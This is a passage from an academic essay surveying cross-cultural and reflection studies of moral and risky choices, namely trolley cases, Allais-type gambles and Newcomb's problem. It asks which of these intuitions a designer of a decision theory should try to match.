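Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, report answers from 70,000 visitors to the Moral Machine website, in 10 languages. Each visitor judged three of Thomson's cases in random order: the bystander's choice (the switch case); the loop, where the one man's body stops the trolley; and the footbridge case, where someone can save the five only by pushing a large man off a bridge into the trolley's path.

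| Case | Would sacrifice the one (average of countries) |
|---|---|
| Switch | 81% |
| Loop | 72% |
| Footbridge | 51% |

The order was the same in all 42 countries. An earlier project found more support for turning the trolley in the switch case than in the loop case in 17 of 19 countries, though the difference was not statistically significant in six of the 17. According to *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas*, the results of a similar 45-country study by Bago and colleagues (2022) broadly matched those from the 42 countries.

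The level of support for sacrificing one person varied much more than the order, and was generally lower in Eastern countries than in Western ones. Researchers had often compared the United States with China or Japan, which exaggerates the contrast because Americans are among the Westerners most willing to make the sacrifice, while Chinese and Japanese people are among the least willing in Asia.

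A shared order is less useful to a designer than a shared verdict. Suppose people in one country treat killing one person to save five as equivalent to losing an extra 1, 2 and 3 lives in the switch, loop and footbridge cases, while people in another treat it as equivalent to losing an extra 2, 3 and 5. Both groups rank the cases in the universal order, but saving five people at the cost of one gains four lives, so only the first group would push the man. A theory matched to what everyone shares could rank the killings by how bad they are, but the size of the penalties would have to come from each culture.

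The footbridge case seems to depend most on culture. Among the countries with the most participants, the gap between the switch and the loop was similar, but the gap between the loop and the footbridge varied widely. On average, 51 per cent would push the man, and countries differed greatly, so most people would almost certainly push him in some countries and refuse in others.

Awad and colleagues connect the differences to *relational mobility*, how easily people in a society can form new relationships. Where mobility was higher, people were more willing to sacrifice one person to save five, with correlations of 0.56 to 0.67 across the three cases. One possible reason is that people trust someone less if she would make that sacrifice, although researchers have shown this only in Western societies. Saying that you would make it would then be riskier where friends are hard to replace, so some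 of the difference between countries may be in what people are willing to say. But Awad and colleagues point out that social pressure could also change what people think, and their data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

One explanation for the universal order is that it comes from basic cognitive processes rather than cultural norms. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* objects that proponents of this explanation give no evidence for it. Norms could also produce the order if every society discouraged people from laying hands on one another, since children everywhere could then learn that pushing someone is worse than pulling a lever. Which explanation is right matters more for predicting whether unstudied populations share the intuition than for matching a decision theory to it.

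### Tibetans, Nicaraguans and Mayans

Some smaller studies have produced very different numbers. *Relativism & Experimental Philosophy*, by Stich, Rose and Machery, describes a 2014 study by Xiang in which 83 per cent of Tibetan Buddhist monks and 64 per cent of lay Tibetans thought it permissible to push the man off the footbridge. Fewer than 15 per cent of Americans agreed.

The American figure is far below the 51 per cent average in the 42-country study, where Americans were relatively willing to sacrifice one person to save others. Part of the gap between Tibetans and Americans may therefore come from the wording of the question or the choice of participants. But even if half of Americans would push the man, a much larger share of the monks would.

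If 95 per cent of the monks would also turn the trolley in the switch case, they rank the two cases in the same order as everyone else. But their answers cast doubt on the idea that people everywhere condemn using a man's body to stop a trolley, which is much closer than the ranking to the judgement a theory would need to reproduce.

Tibetans are one exception, and small-scale farmers in Nicaragua are another. Winking and Koster (2021), in *Small-scale utilitarianism*, found high acceptance of sacrifice among these farmers. People in the Asian countries in the larger studies tend to be more cautious than people in the Western ones, but this pattern of caution does not hold for traditional societies in general.

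In 2010, Abarbanell and Hauser found a different kind of exception among rural Mayans in Chiapas, Mexico, most of whom had little schooling. Each experiment had about 30 participants. The villagers judged cases modelled on the switch and the footbridge much as internet users elsewhere did, but they did not think causing harm was worse than allowing it, for example by failing to warn the victim.

If this result is right, it is a problem for Conitzer and colleagues' suggestion of labelling one action as passive, because a designer who wanted to match the villagers' judgements would have no reason to use the label. However, Stich and colleagues also mention a very large unpublished study by Kneer and colleagues that found little cultural variation in how much the distinction between acting and failing to act matters. Thirty villagers are too few to settle the question, but even a large study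 could miss a few small societies that don't make the distinction.

Most people think that harming someone by accident is less bad than doing it on purpose. The anthropologist H. Clark Barrett and his colleagues studied this distinction in small-scale societies in 2016. Awad and colleagues report that the distinction matters more in some cultures than in others, and that it disappears in some small-scale societies.

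How much less harshly a society judges accidental killings than intentional ones affects how much risk a theory should allow. Suppose a hunter has a 1 per cent chance of accidentally killing someone hidden in the bushes. If his society gives an intentional killing a penalty of 1,000 points and an accidental one 100, the expected penalty for shooting is 1 point. If it gives both 1,000, the expected penalty is 10 points. A shot worth 5 points to him is acceptable in the first society and wrong in the second.

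### Different beliefs or different principles

People can disagree about a case without disagreeing about morality. Suppose a monk believes that the man on the footbridge will be reborn, and an American believes that death is the end. Even if both think that one should do whatever leaves people best off, they might disagree about pushing him because they have different beliefs about what happens to him when he dies.

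A decision theory can easily handle this kind of difference because it separates beliefs from utilities. The monk and the American could have the same utilities and choice rule, and the theory would still recommend different choices because their beliefs differ. The fact that judgements differ therefore supports a separate theory for each culture less than it first appears to.

Researchers have seldom checked whether moral disagreements between cultures come from disagreements about facts. Stich and colleagues name two exceptions. In the 1950s, the philosopher Richard Brandt compared the moral judgements of Hopi people with those he expected from Americans of European descent, and looked for differences in factual belief that might explain the disagreements. Much later, Peng and colleagues asked Chinese and American participants about framing an innocent man to prevent a riot that would kill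 many people, and the two groups gave different answers. Neither Brandt nor Peng and colleagues found a factual disagreement that explained the moral one.

These two studies are some evidence that cultures differ in their principles. But it is hard to rule out every difference in belief that might explain the results. Stich and colleagues conclude that the research as a whole has not convincingly shown that underlying moral principles vary between groups. A designer who wants to match local intuitions should at least ask people what they think will happen in a case, as well as what they think is right.

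### Knobe against Stich and Machery

Philosophers who have read the same experiments disagree about whether intuitions differ much. In 2019, Joshua Knobe cited 30 studies with 12,696 participants as evidence that philosophical intuitions are surprisingly similar across groups. Stich and Machery (2021), in *Demographic Differences in Philosophical Intuition*, accuse him of cherry-picking and list 100 studies that report differences.

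Their list has more than 40 million participants, but 39.6 million of them come from the Moral Machine's self-driving car experiment, which Awad and colleagues published in 2018. The 39.6 million figure probably counts decisions rather than people, since visitors typically made more than a dozen each. Without the three largest studies, the total is about 93,000.

The length of the list is also weaker evidence than it seems. Stich and Machery included only studies that reported a difference, so the list cannot show how often researchers looked for a difference and found none. Many of the studies compare men with women, or people with different personalities, rather than cultures. Stich and Machery do not give the sizes of the differences but say that some are rather small.

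Knobe accepts that the differences are real, but argues in *Difference and Robustness in the Patterns of Philosophical Intuition Across Demographic Groups* that the same studies often show a striking similarity. In one study, more than 2,000 people in 19 countries imagined disagreeing with someone about whether a thing was beautiful. They could answer that only one person was correct, that both were correct, or that it made no sense to talk about correctness. The proportions differed between regions, but in every region the fewest people answered that only one person was correct.

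In another of his examples, an apparent reversal between cultures seems to come from how people regard chiefs, rather than from what they mean by "intentional". Americans tend to say that a person who knowingly causes a side effect without caring about it does so intentionally if it is harmful, but not if it is helpful. Researchers found the opposite in some Pacific societies when the person in the story was a High Chief. When they told people in Samoa and Vanuatu the same story about a commoner, participants were much less inclined to call the helpful side effect intentional.

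Much of the dispute depends on what counts as a difference in intuitions. Stich and Machery count any reported difference between groups, while Knobe asks whether the groups show the same general pattern. One could also count only reversals, where most people in one group give one answer and most people in another give the opposite.

Counting reversals can mislead too, because a small difference between cultures can reverse the majority answer. In one story used in research on names, John has heard only that "Gödel" is the man who proved a certain theorem. A man called Schmidt actually proved it, and Gödel stole the credit. Participants decide whom John is talking about when he says "Gödel". An influential 2004 study suggested that Asian participants mostly choose Schmidt, while Western participants do not. Knobe (2021), in *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable Across Both Demographic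 Groups and Situations*, pools later research on this and similar stories. The answer corresponding to Gödel received 56 per cent of Western responses and 45 per cent of Asian ones.

The majority view therefore reverses, but culture explains very little of the disagreement. If a share p of one group and a share q of another give a particular answer, the chance that a random member of one group disagrees with a random member of the other is p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). The table compares the research on names, Xiang's footbridge result (taking the American figure as 15 per cent) and an invented example.

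| Question | Share in each group | Does the majority reverse? | Two people from the same group disagree | One person from each group disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom a name refers to | 56% and 45% | yes | 49% and 50% | 51% |
| Pushing the man (monks, Americans) | 83% and 15% | yes | 28% and 26% | 73% |
| Turning the trolley (invented) | 95% and 60% | no | 10% and 48% | 41% |

On the question about names, a Westerner is nearly as likely to disagree with another Westerner as with someone from Asia. The monks and the Americans, by contrast, do disagree as groups. In the invented example, most people in both countries would turn the trolley, but a person from the first country is about four times as likely to disagree with someone from the second as with a compatriot. Counting only the cases where the two majorities give opposite answers would treat the first two rows alike and leave out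 the third.

Which cultural differences matter depends on how designers plan to use the intuitions. If the theory has to give the majority's verdict, they should look for cases where the majorities in two cultures disagree. If it averages the weights that people give to different considerations, as Noothigattu and colleagues' voting system does, a large difference matters even when the majorities agree.

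Even if Knobe is right, this does not mean that there is a universal intuition to match. One of his best examples comes from a study of 5,268 people in 21 places, some of whom considered a universe where earlier events determine everything that happens. About 47 per cent of this group said that people there could have free will, and 53 per cent said they could not. This disagreement was stable across world regions, with no significant difference between them, so a theory that matched only what nearly everyone believes would have nothing to match here.

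Knobe's evidence is also strongest for topics other than morality, such as knowledge, free will and names. Knobe suggests that culture may have little effect on intuitions about these topics because people rarely discuss them, whereas parents talk to their children about right and wrong all the time. If he is right, his results are only weak evidence that moral intuitions are universal.

Stich and Machery also argue, and Knobe accepts, that professional philosophers often have unusual intuitions. For example, many philosophers have thought that whether someone knows something depends partly on how much is at stake for her, but a study of 3,530 people in 19 countries found virtually no sign of this in their judgements. Decision theorists therefore cannot assume that other people share their judgements about Newcomb's problem or the Smoking Lesion.

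### Choices under risk

Cross-cultural evidence about risk is scarcer, but it suggests that people in many countries depart from expected utility theory in similar ways. The best-known account of these departures is prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. It holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from some starting point rather than by what they end up with, and that a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases.

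Suppose one woman chooses between $500 for certain and an even chance of $1,000. Another receives $1,000 and has to choose between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing it all. Both are choosing between ending up with $500 and having an even chance of $1,000 or nothing. Prospect theory predicts that the first will tend to take the sure thing and the second will tend to gamble.

In 2020, Ruggeri and colleagues repeated tests of prospect theory in many countries. Knobe cites this work as part of growing evidence that inconsistencies of this kind occur across a wide range of cultures. If so, these inconsistencies are better candidates for universal intuitions than many moral judgements.

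But few people would want a theory of rational choice to copy these choices. A theory that describes outcomes by what people end up with cannot recommend the sure thing to one woman and the gamble to the other. It could if it treated "$500 after a loss" and "$500 after a gain" as different outcomes, but the women may not think that the difference should matter. Like favouritism toward one's own group, these choices suggest that a designer needs more reason to match an intuition than the number of people who have it.

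### Shared values and local biases

The trolley results suggest that cultures share one part of their moral thinking and differ in another. *Moral judgments are value-based decisions driven by culturally stable valuations* uses a model of how people reach a decision to try to separate the two.

The model starts with ratings that Cohen and colleagues collected from American undergraduates, who scored the value of various people and things on a scale where a chimpanzee was worth 1,000 points. Students in Britain and China then faced choices such as whether to save a soldier who was about to die if this would kill a nun instead. The choices involved 23 kinds of people, including thieves, judges, orphans and astronauts. The first experiment compared individuals, and the other two also compared groups of up to 53.

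According to the model, a person facing such a choice gradually accumulates evidence about which option is more valuable. She acts if the evidence reaches one threshold and does nothing if it reaches the other. If she starts closer to the threshold for doing nothing, she needs more evidence to act. The researchers interpret this as thinking that a mistaken rescue is worse than a mistaken failure to rescue.

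The researchers tested whether the American values could predict the choices and response times of the other students.

| Experiment | Participants analysed | Variation explained without a bias | Variation explained with a bias | Fitted shift toward doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, individuals | 32 | 84% | 88% | 10% |
| Britain, groups | 58 | 91% | 91% | 4% |
| China, groups | 39 | 32% | 93% | 57% |

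The American values fitted the British answers well with little or no bias. They fitted the Chinese answers badly until the researchers let the starting point move, and then they fitted them slightly better than the British answers.

A simple random walk shows what such a shift does. Let the two thresholds be equally far from the midpoint, and let s be the fraction of that distance by which the starting point moves toward doing nothing. Let k measure how strongly the values favour acting, relative to the noise in the evidence. The probability of acting is:

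P(act) = (1 − e^(−k(1 − s))) / (1 − e^(−2k))

When the options are equally valuable (k = 0), this becomes (1 − s)/2. The researchers' own model is more complicated, but the bias has a similar effect.

| Values | No bias | Shift of 10% | Shift of 57% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly favour acting (k = 3) | 95% | 94% | 73% |
| Equal (k = 0) | 50% | 45% | 22% |
| Strongly favour doing nothing (k = −3) | 5% | 3% | 1% |

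Two people can therefore agree about the value of everyone involved and still often make different choices. Their choices differ most when the values are close. This would explain why Chinese participants are less willing to act in trolley cases even though they rank the cases in the same order as everyone else.

One set of values might serve every culture, with a single number for each culture's reluctance to act. For a designer, this would be much simpler than a separate theory for each culture. It would also accommodate supporters of universal intuitions, through the shared values, and supporters of local ones, through the number that varies.

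The evidence for this division is limited. The researchers estimated the 57 per cent shift from the same Chinese answers that the model was meant to explain, so they did not predict how cautious the Chinese students would be. They also estimated several other numbers, such as the amount of noise. The model still explained 88 per cent of the variation in data held back from the fitting, which is reassuring about the fit. But the researchers did not ask the Chinese students to value the 23 kinds of people directly, which would have been a simpler test of whether the values are shared.

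A single bias also does not obviously explain the 42-country results. If people in some countries are just more reluctant to act, it is unclear why the gap between the loop and footbridge cases varies so much more across countries than the gap between the switch and loop cases. Cultures may also differ in how they regard physical force or using someone as a means.

Calling the local part a bias raises a further problem. Someone who refuses to kill one person to save five may be applying a moral constraint, and the model cannot distinguish this from excessive caution. Moral theories disagree about which it is. If reluctance to kill belongs to the local part, the shared part may cover whose life is more valuable but not whether it is permissible to kill to save that life.

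Even the intuitions that cultures share may be unsuitable for a decision theory. The values give different scores to people in different social roles. Among the British students, a model based on these values explained 87 per cent of the variation in choices, while the difference in group size explained 34 per cent. A hospital that matched these values would give some patients priority because of their occupation or social standing. Many people who endorse the ranking in a quick experiment might object to that.

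### Who is missing

Awad and colleagues estimate that a third of the Moral Machine visitors who answered the trolley cases were young, college-educated men. This probably affects the results, because younger people and men tend to be more willing to sacrifice one person. Awad and colleagues cite research in which 45 to 60 per cent of people born after 1990 accepted the sacrifice in cases like the footbridge, a share that had risen steadily over several decades. The acceptance rate would probably have been lower in an older sample, and it may be higher if people in the same countries are surveyed in thirty years.

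None of the 42 countries that Awad and colleagues studied is in Africa, and only Israel and Turkey are in the Middle East. The British and Chinese evidence about shared values comes entirely from university participants. Small-scale societies, which produced the most surprising results, appear mainly in studies with a few dozen or a few hundred people. Awad and colleagues know of no study that has collected moral preferences from representative samples in as many countries as theirs.

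The choice of cases matters as much as the choice of people. The 42-country study did not include the transplant, so it does not show whether people everywhere think the surgeon must refrain. The closest of its three cases is the footbridge, which also involves using an innocent man's body to save five others, and about half the participants would have pushed him. In the mostly Western studies of the transplant, more than 80 per cent refused to kill the patient. People may think it especially wrong for a doctor to kill a patient, or the two sets of participants may have been different. To find out, researchers would have to put both cases to the same people, including people in places the large surveys have left out.

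## What reflection does to people's choices

Surveys that compare cultures mostly record people's first answers. Anyone who wants a decision theory to match the choices people endorse after reflection needs to know how those answers change when people hear arguments or notice their own contradictions. Savage changed his mind about Allais's gambles, but he had his own axioms to defend. Since the 1960s, researchers have put similar gambles to people who have no theory to defend.

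### The early experiments

MacCrimmon (1968) tested 38 business people. As Mongin describes the experiment, they first chose between gambles much like Allais's. They then read two written answers that supposedly came from other participants. One defended choosing Gambles 2 and 4 with a paraphrase of Independence, and the other defended choosing Gambles 1 and 4 by appealing to the value of certainty. Participants wrote down which answer they preferred and why, and repeated the exercise with small variations. Finally, MacCrimmon interviewed them face to face, and they moved toward Independence during the interviews.

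It is hard to know why they changed their minds. MacCrimmon meant the interviews partly as a check that people had understood the two answers, but an experimenter who explains an argument can easily persuade someone by accident. He also doesn't report how many of those who changed their minds ended up with choices consistent with the reasons they accepted.

Slovic and Tversky (1974) replaced the interview with a second round of choices. Before it, participants read an argument against their own first choices, so those who had followed Independence read a defence of Allais and those who had violated it read a defence of Savage. In the second round, 17 of the 29 participants chose Gambles 1 and 4.

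Slovic and Tversky then gave the same arguments to 39 other people, who rated them before making choices. These people tended to rate Allais's argument higher, but their choices clearly followed Savage's. Slovic and Tversky couldn't reconcile the two experiments and drew no overall conclusion.

In the same year, Moskowitz let participants discuss the arguments with one another between two rounds of choices. Their choices moved toward Independence, although a significant proportion of participants kept Allais's answers.

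MacCrimmon and Larsson (1979) asked 19 people to choose between many gambles and then rate general rules from 0 (complete disagreement) to 10 (complete agreement). On average, participants rated a rule of preferring certainty higher than rules like Independence. But the average ratings were all rather high, so participants may have been inclined to agree with whatever they read.

Their ratings did not always match their choices. In gambles with a shared part, like Allais's, 10 of the 19 consistently chose as Independence requires, yet on average these 10 rated the certainty rule higher. Other gambles tested Independence by reducing two probabilities by the same factor. For example, someone would violate Independence by preferring a sure $500,000 to a 10/11 chance of $2,500,000, but a 10 per cent chance of $2,500,000 to an 11 per cent chance of $500,000. The 12 people who clearly violated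 Independence in gambles of this kind did rate the certainty rule higher.

MacCrimmon and Larsson concluded that many careful, intelligent people violate expected utility theory even on reflection. But their participants had no chance to revise their choices, and the averages don't show how many individuals chose in line with the rules they approved of. According to Mongin, a 2017 doctoral thesis by Vincent Eli identified the individuals who did. More of them endorsed a rule based on certainty than one like Independence, though Mongin thinks someone should check this with a wider set of rules.

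### A larger test with real money

All of these samples were small, and Slovic and Tversky's participants chose between imaginary prizes. More recently, 147 volunteers at the University of Osnabrück took a version of Slovic and Tversky's first test for real money. They answered 32 questions, and their pay depended on their choice in one of them, which a computer picked at random.

Under Savage's rule, people choosing between two gambles should ignore any tickets that pay the same in both. Two pairs of gambles tested this rule. Within each pair, tickets 26 to 100 paid the same in both gambles. After the first round, everyone saw their two choices with an argument against them, and then chose again.

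| First pair of choices | Followed Savage's rule afterwards | Broke it afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Followed Savage's rule (87 people) | 54 | 33 |
| Broke it (60 people) | 32 | 28 |

After reading an argument, 65 of the 147 people switched sides. Nearly as many adopted the rule as abandoned it, so the number following it only fell from 87 to 86.

The kind of violation also changed. At first, the violations were split fairly evenly between Allais's pattern, which is to play safe in the first choice and gamble in the second, and the reverse. Afterwards, 50 people chose Allais's pattern and only 11 chose the reverse. We would expect this shift if people were responding to reasons, because there is a well-known argument for Allais's pattern and none for the reverse. Reflection also created a clear Allais paradox in a group that had not shown one before.

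### Choosing the rule first

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) first asked 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, which general rules they wanted their choices to follow.

Picking a rule could affect what people earned. Suppose a woman picks transitivity and then chooses gamble A over B and B over C. The researchers may pay her as if she had chosen A over C, without asking her. If she had not picked transitivity, she would choose between A and C herself. The rules appeared as diagrams in which coloured circles stood for unknown gambles worth up to $30.

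People picked six standard axioms as rules they wanted to follow about 85 per cent of the time. Eighty-three per cent picked Independence, but 75 per cent of those people then violated it in gambles that Nielsen and Rehbeck had selected to produce violations. Across all the questions, people who had picked an axiom violated it more often (30 per cent of the time) than people who had not (24 per cent).

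Each person then saw the rule she had picked next to the choices that broke it. She could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or leave the conflict alone. Across the six axioms, people changed their choices to fit the rule in 47 per cent of cases, dropped the rule in 13 per cent and left the conflict alone in 37 per cent. For Independence alone, 34 per cent changed their choices and 16 per cent dropped the rule. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that violations of the axioms are often mistakes by people's own standards.

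*Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) modifies their procedure and gets a different answer. It covers four axioms, including a close relative of Independence. Depending on the axiom, from about 40 per cent to above 80 per cent of people initially picked it. About a quarter of participants violated an axiom in a clearly interpretable way, and nearly 70 per cent of these violations were intentional.

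### Why the results differ

One reason is that researchers offered different arguments. If the Osnabrück researchers had shown only Savage's argument, and only to people who broke his rule, 119 of the 147 people (81 per cent) would have ended up following the rule, assuming everyone else kept their answers. If the researchers had shown only Allais's argument, and only to people who followed the rule, 54 (37 per cent) would have ended up following it. An experimenter with one argument could therefore have reported a large shift toward the rule or away from it.

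Another reason is that a rule can seem better before people see what it implies. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants judged Independence as a pattern of coloured circles, without an example in which following it felt wrong. They had already chosen the rule when they saw that their gambles conflicted with it, and some may have changed their gambles to stand by it. The Osnabrück participants had not committed to any rule, and they read about specific gambles.

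The available alternatives also matter. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants could let an axiom choose for them or choose for themselves, but they could not pick a rival rule such as "take a sure thing when you can get one". MacCrimmon and Larsson included a rule like that, and people preferred it on average. A high rate of picking Independence shows that people find it attractive, but they may find a conflicting rule more attractive.

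### Endorsing a rule or yielding to the experimenter

People who change their answers in a laboratory may only be doing what they think the experimenter wants. To test for this, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each axiom, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, you prefer C to A". People picked the axioms about 85 per cent of the time and their opposites only about 11 per cent of the time, so they were not agreeing to everything. The test is less effective at ruling out deference, because the opposites are absurd and a participant who wanted to please the experimenter could easily guess which rules a researcher would approve of.

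Some people picked rules rather freely. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's data, 60 per cent of participants picked all six axioms, but only 39 per cent did so without also picking any of the opposites. Understanding seems to help, since participants who scored higher on a comprehension measure were more likely to pick Independence and less likely to pick its opposite.

A shorter online experiment by Nielsen and Rehbeck is harder to interpret. Participants took the cognitive reflection test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers, and those who did worse were more likely to revise their gambles to fit Independence. They may have made more careless mistakes and been glad to correct them, or deferred more readily to a rule on the screen. Someone who thinks revised choices have authority because they are more reflective would probably have hoped for the opposite result.

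The Osnabrück results are some evidence that people weren't simply following whatever advice they received. If they had been, both arguments should have converted the same share of readers. But Savage's argument brought 53 per cent of its readers into line with his rule, while Allais's brought 36 per cent to his pattern. In a related experiment, reading both arguments rather than only the one against their choices made no difference to whether people switched.

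Some of the switching probably had nothing to do with the arguments. One of Nielsen and Rehbeck's axioms required only that people give the same answer whenever they face the same choice, and 46 per cent of those who picked this axiom violated it. The Osnabrück experiment had no group that chose a second time without reading anything, so we can't tell how many of the 65 people would have switched anyway.

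A person who had really adopted Savage's rule would also apply it to new gambles. The Osnabrück participants only repeated two earlier choices, minutes after reading an argument about them. Finishing with new gambles, as Mongin proposes, would be a better test, and bringing people back months later with a different experimenter would be better still.

### Moral judgements

Researchers can pay people for their choices between gambles, but they can't run the transplant case for real. In experiments on moral reflection, they instead vary how long people think about a story or which arguments they read.

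Extra time alone seems to have little effect on people's moral judgements. In *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* (2016), Tinghög and colleagues gave trolley-type dilemmas to more than 1,400 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States. Some had to answer quickly, others had to wait, and some had to answer while doing a distracting task. Neither the time pressure nor the distraction affected their judgements.

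Time may matter more when people have an argument to think about. Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012), in *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, told people about consensual incest between adults and then gave them either a strong or a weak argument that it was not wrong. The strong argument was more persuasive only among people who had extra time to deliberate. A supporter of reflective judgements would hope for this result, but as with the gambles, the experimenters decided which side got an argument.

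*Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) found that the order in which people saw moral cases affected professional philosophers' judgements about as much as everyone else's. Someone who considers the footbridge case first, for example, may then be more reluctant to turn the trolley in the switch case. If long reflection produces stability, philosophers' judgements should be unusually stable, because they have spent years thinking about moral cases.

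The order of the cases also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. This poses a difficulty for reflective equilibrium. If the order shifts people's judgements, and they then choose principles to fit those judgements, two philosophers could reach different equilibria only because their textbooks presented the cases in different orders.

In a second study, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants pause and encouraged them to consider other ways of describing the case. This did not reduce the effects of order or wording. Philosophers who said they were experts on the issue, or had held a stable opinion about it beforehand, were just as susceptible.

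These effects are probably largest in cases where people feel torn, as many do about the footbridge. A philosopher whose answer to that case depends on what she read a minute earlier may still have a fixed view about the surgeon. Designers could check this by varying the order and wording of the cases, then give less weight to the judgements that change.

### Expert opinion on Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem is a good test of whether expertise brings agreement, because specialists agree on the facts of the case but have argued about it for more than fifty years. According to *Newcomb's Problem*, when Robert Nozick introduced it to philosophers in 1969, he reported that people divided almost evenly and that each half thought the other was "just being silly".

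*Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?*, a LessWrong post, collects results from the first PhilPapers survey of philosophers and a 2012 survey of the forum's readers. Its table also includes two polls of newspaper and magazine readers, but leaves out people who gave no preference, including most of the undergraduates.

| Group | People who gave a preference | One box | Two boxes |
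|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy undergraduates | 75 | 53% | 47% |
| Philosophy faculty | 490 | 40% | 60% |
| Decision theory specialists | 27 | 30% | 70% |
| LessWrong readers | 804 | 90% | 10% |
| *Scientific American* readers | 652 | 74% | 26% |
| *Guardian* readers | 31,854 | 53.5% | 46.5% |

Within academic philosophy, support for taking both boxes rises with specialization. The survey did not follow anyone over time, so we can't tell whether specialists came to favor two boxes by understanding the problem better, as a causalist could say, or were different from the start. Among undergraduates with a preference, 35 would take two boxes and 40 would take one. If the two-boxers were about 2.7 times as likely to become decision theorists, the specialists would divide 70 to 30 without anyone having changed their mind. The comparison also includes only 27 specialists, so the true division could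 be quite different.

Many LessWrong readers have also thought about the problem a lot, yet they overwhelmingly take one box, which complicates the causalist's account. In a separate poll on the forum, 77 per cent of respondents were at least 80 per cent confident in that choice. According to the post, nearly everything on the forum about decision theory had argued for or assumed taking one box. Philosophy students may hear a better case for two boxes than LessWrong readers do, and LessWrong may attract people who already favour taking one box. Either way, two communities that discuss the problem at length have moved in opposite directions.

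Philosophers have not moved noticeably closer to agreement since then either. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, about 40 per cent accepted or leaned toward taking two boxes and 31 per cent toward taking one. The rest were undecided, were unfamiliar with the problem or held some other view. Among those who favoured one or two boxes, the split was roughly 56 to 44 for two.

Caspar Oesterheld and Johannes Treutlein collected all the polls and surveys on Newcomb's problem they could find. Professional philosophers, especially decision theorists, mostly favoured taking both boxes, while other groups tended to favour taking one. The largest polls came closest to an even split. Respondents to most of these polls chose to take part, so a lead of a few points among *Guardian* readers is weak evidence about people in general.

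The polls also leave unclear which question people are answering. *Normative uncertainty in Newcomb's problem* distinguishes what someone would do from what she thinks the best theory recommends. Suppose a woman gives only a 1 in 10 chance to the theories that recommend taking one box, and the predictor is never wrong. Taking both boxes costs her $999,000 if those theories are right, while taking one costs her $1,000 if they are wrong. She might sensibly take one box even though she believes that causal decision theory, which recommends taking both, is probably correct. If the opaque box held at most $2,000, either mistake would cost her $1,000, so she should take both.

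### What non-philosophers think they are choosing

In early studies, most non-philosophers took one box. MacCrimmon and Larsson put Newcomb's problem to 19 participants in 1979, and 17 took one box. But it was unclear whether these people thought their choice could affect the earlier prediction. In 1992, Shafir and Tversky tried to rule this out by making the predictor a computer program that relied on an existing database, and 65 per cent of 40 participants still took one box.

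*The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reports two experiments with opposite majorities. In both, a game show host offers the participant $1,000. A machine has already put $1 million in her bank account if it predicted that she would refuse, and nothing if it predicted that she would accept. Refusing is equivalent to taking one box. In the first experiment, 85 per cent of 99 people refused the money. In the second, 66 per cent of 92 took it.

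The experiments differed in three ways. The second experiment's story added that the machine bases its prediction on information it collected before the show. The second experiment also asked comprehension questions about what happens if the machine is wrong, while the first asked only about cases where it is right. Finally, the participants came from different online platforms. The researchers suspect that the comprehension questions mattered most, because they drew attention to the fact that the million is either in the account or not, whatever the participant does now.

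If so, many people who take one box may be treating a strong correlation as a cause. That would be a reason to discount their answers, but the second experiment's questions may also have led people to take two boxes by making the machine's mistakes seem more likely than they were. In the story, the machine had made two million predictions without an error. Both experiments also excluded about 71 per cent of the people recruited, leaving mostly those who could answer detailed questions about the stories.

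The researchers then asked about people's reasons. Causal decision theorists distinguish what they would choose from what they would like to learn they had chosen. They take the $1,000, but if they woke up unable to remember their decision, they would be glad to hear that they had refused it, because they would then almost certainly be millionaires. In the second experiment, only 5 of the 61 people who took the money said they would prefer to learn that they had refused it.

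The researchers conclude that ordinary two-boxers don't draw the causalist's distinction. People may instead want to hear that they acted sensibly, even when hearing that they hadn't would be more profitable. In either case, their answers are poor evidence that they accept causal decision theory.

People who take one box in Newcomb's problem do not necessarily accept evidential decision theory. When Schwarz taught the problem to undergraduates, some took one box and some took two, but few of the one-boxers reasoned as evidential decision theorists. A designer who treated one-boxing as support for the theory would have been wrong about most of the one-boxers in that class.

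## Ways of choosing which intuitions to match

A designer could choose which intuitions a decision theory should match by asking what the theory is for, which intuitions are reliable, or which ones nearly everyone accepts. If she still can't decide, she could divide her confidence among several sets of intuitions and hedge between them. Some intuitions vary between countries and others change when people hear an argument, but neither fact settles which ones the theory should match.

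### What the theory is for

Suppose a passenger runs off without paying a taxi driver the $20 fare. Reporting him would take the driver two hours, in which she could earn $30, and would give her an even chance of recovering the fare. She loses $20 if she lets him go and an average of $40 if she reports him (the $20 fare plus $30 in missed earnings, minus an expected $10 recovered).

A model that predicts what drivers do has to match their actual reactions. Freiman (2015), in *How Neuroscience Can Vindicate Moral Intuition*, notes that people generally punish in proportion to their anger, whatever good the punishment will do. The model should therefore predict that some drivers will report him even at a loss to themselves. A program that advises this driver should instead match her judgment after she has calmed down, when she may decide that she would rather keep working.

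A rule for all drivers has to account for how passengers will respond to it. Suppose a city has 100,000 rides a month, and 1 in 1,000 passengers runs off if passengers expect drivers to report them, but 1 in 20 does if they don't. If every driver reports, drivers lose a total of 100 × $40 = $4,000 a month. If none does, they lose 5,000 × $20 = $100,000. One driver's report has almost no effect on what passengers expect, so each driver saves money by letting her own passenger go, even though drivers as a group lose much less if they all report.

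| Use of the theory | Judgements to match | Result in the taxi case |
|---|---|---|
| Predict what drivers do | their immediate reactions | some report him in anger |
| Advise one driver | what she endorses after reflection | she may let him go |
| Set a rule for all drivers | what works if everyone follows it | report him |

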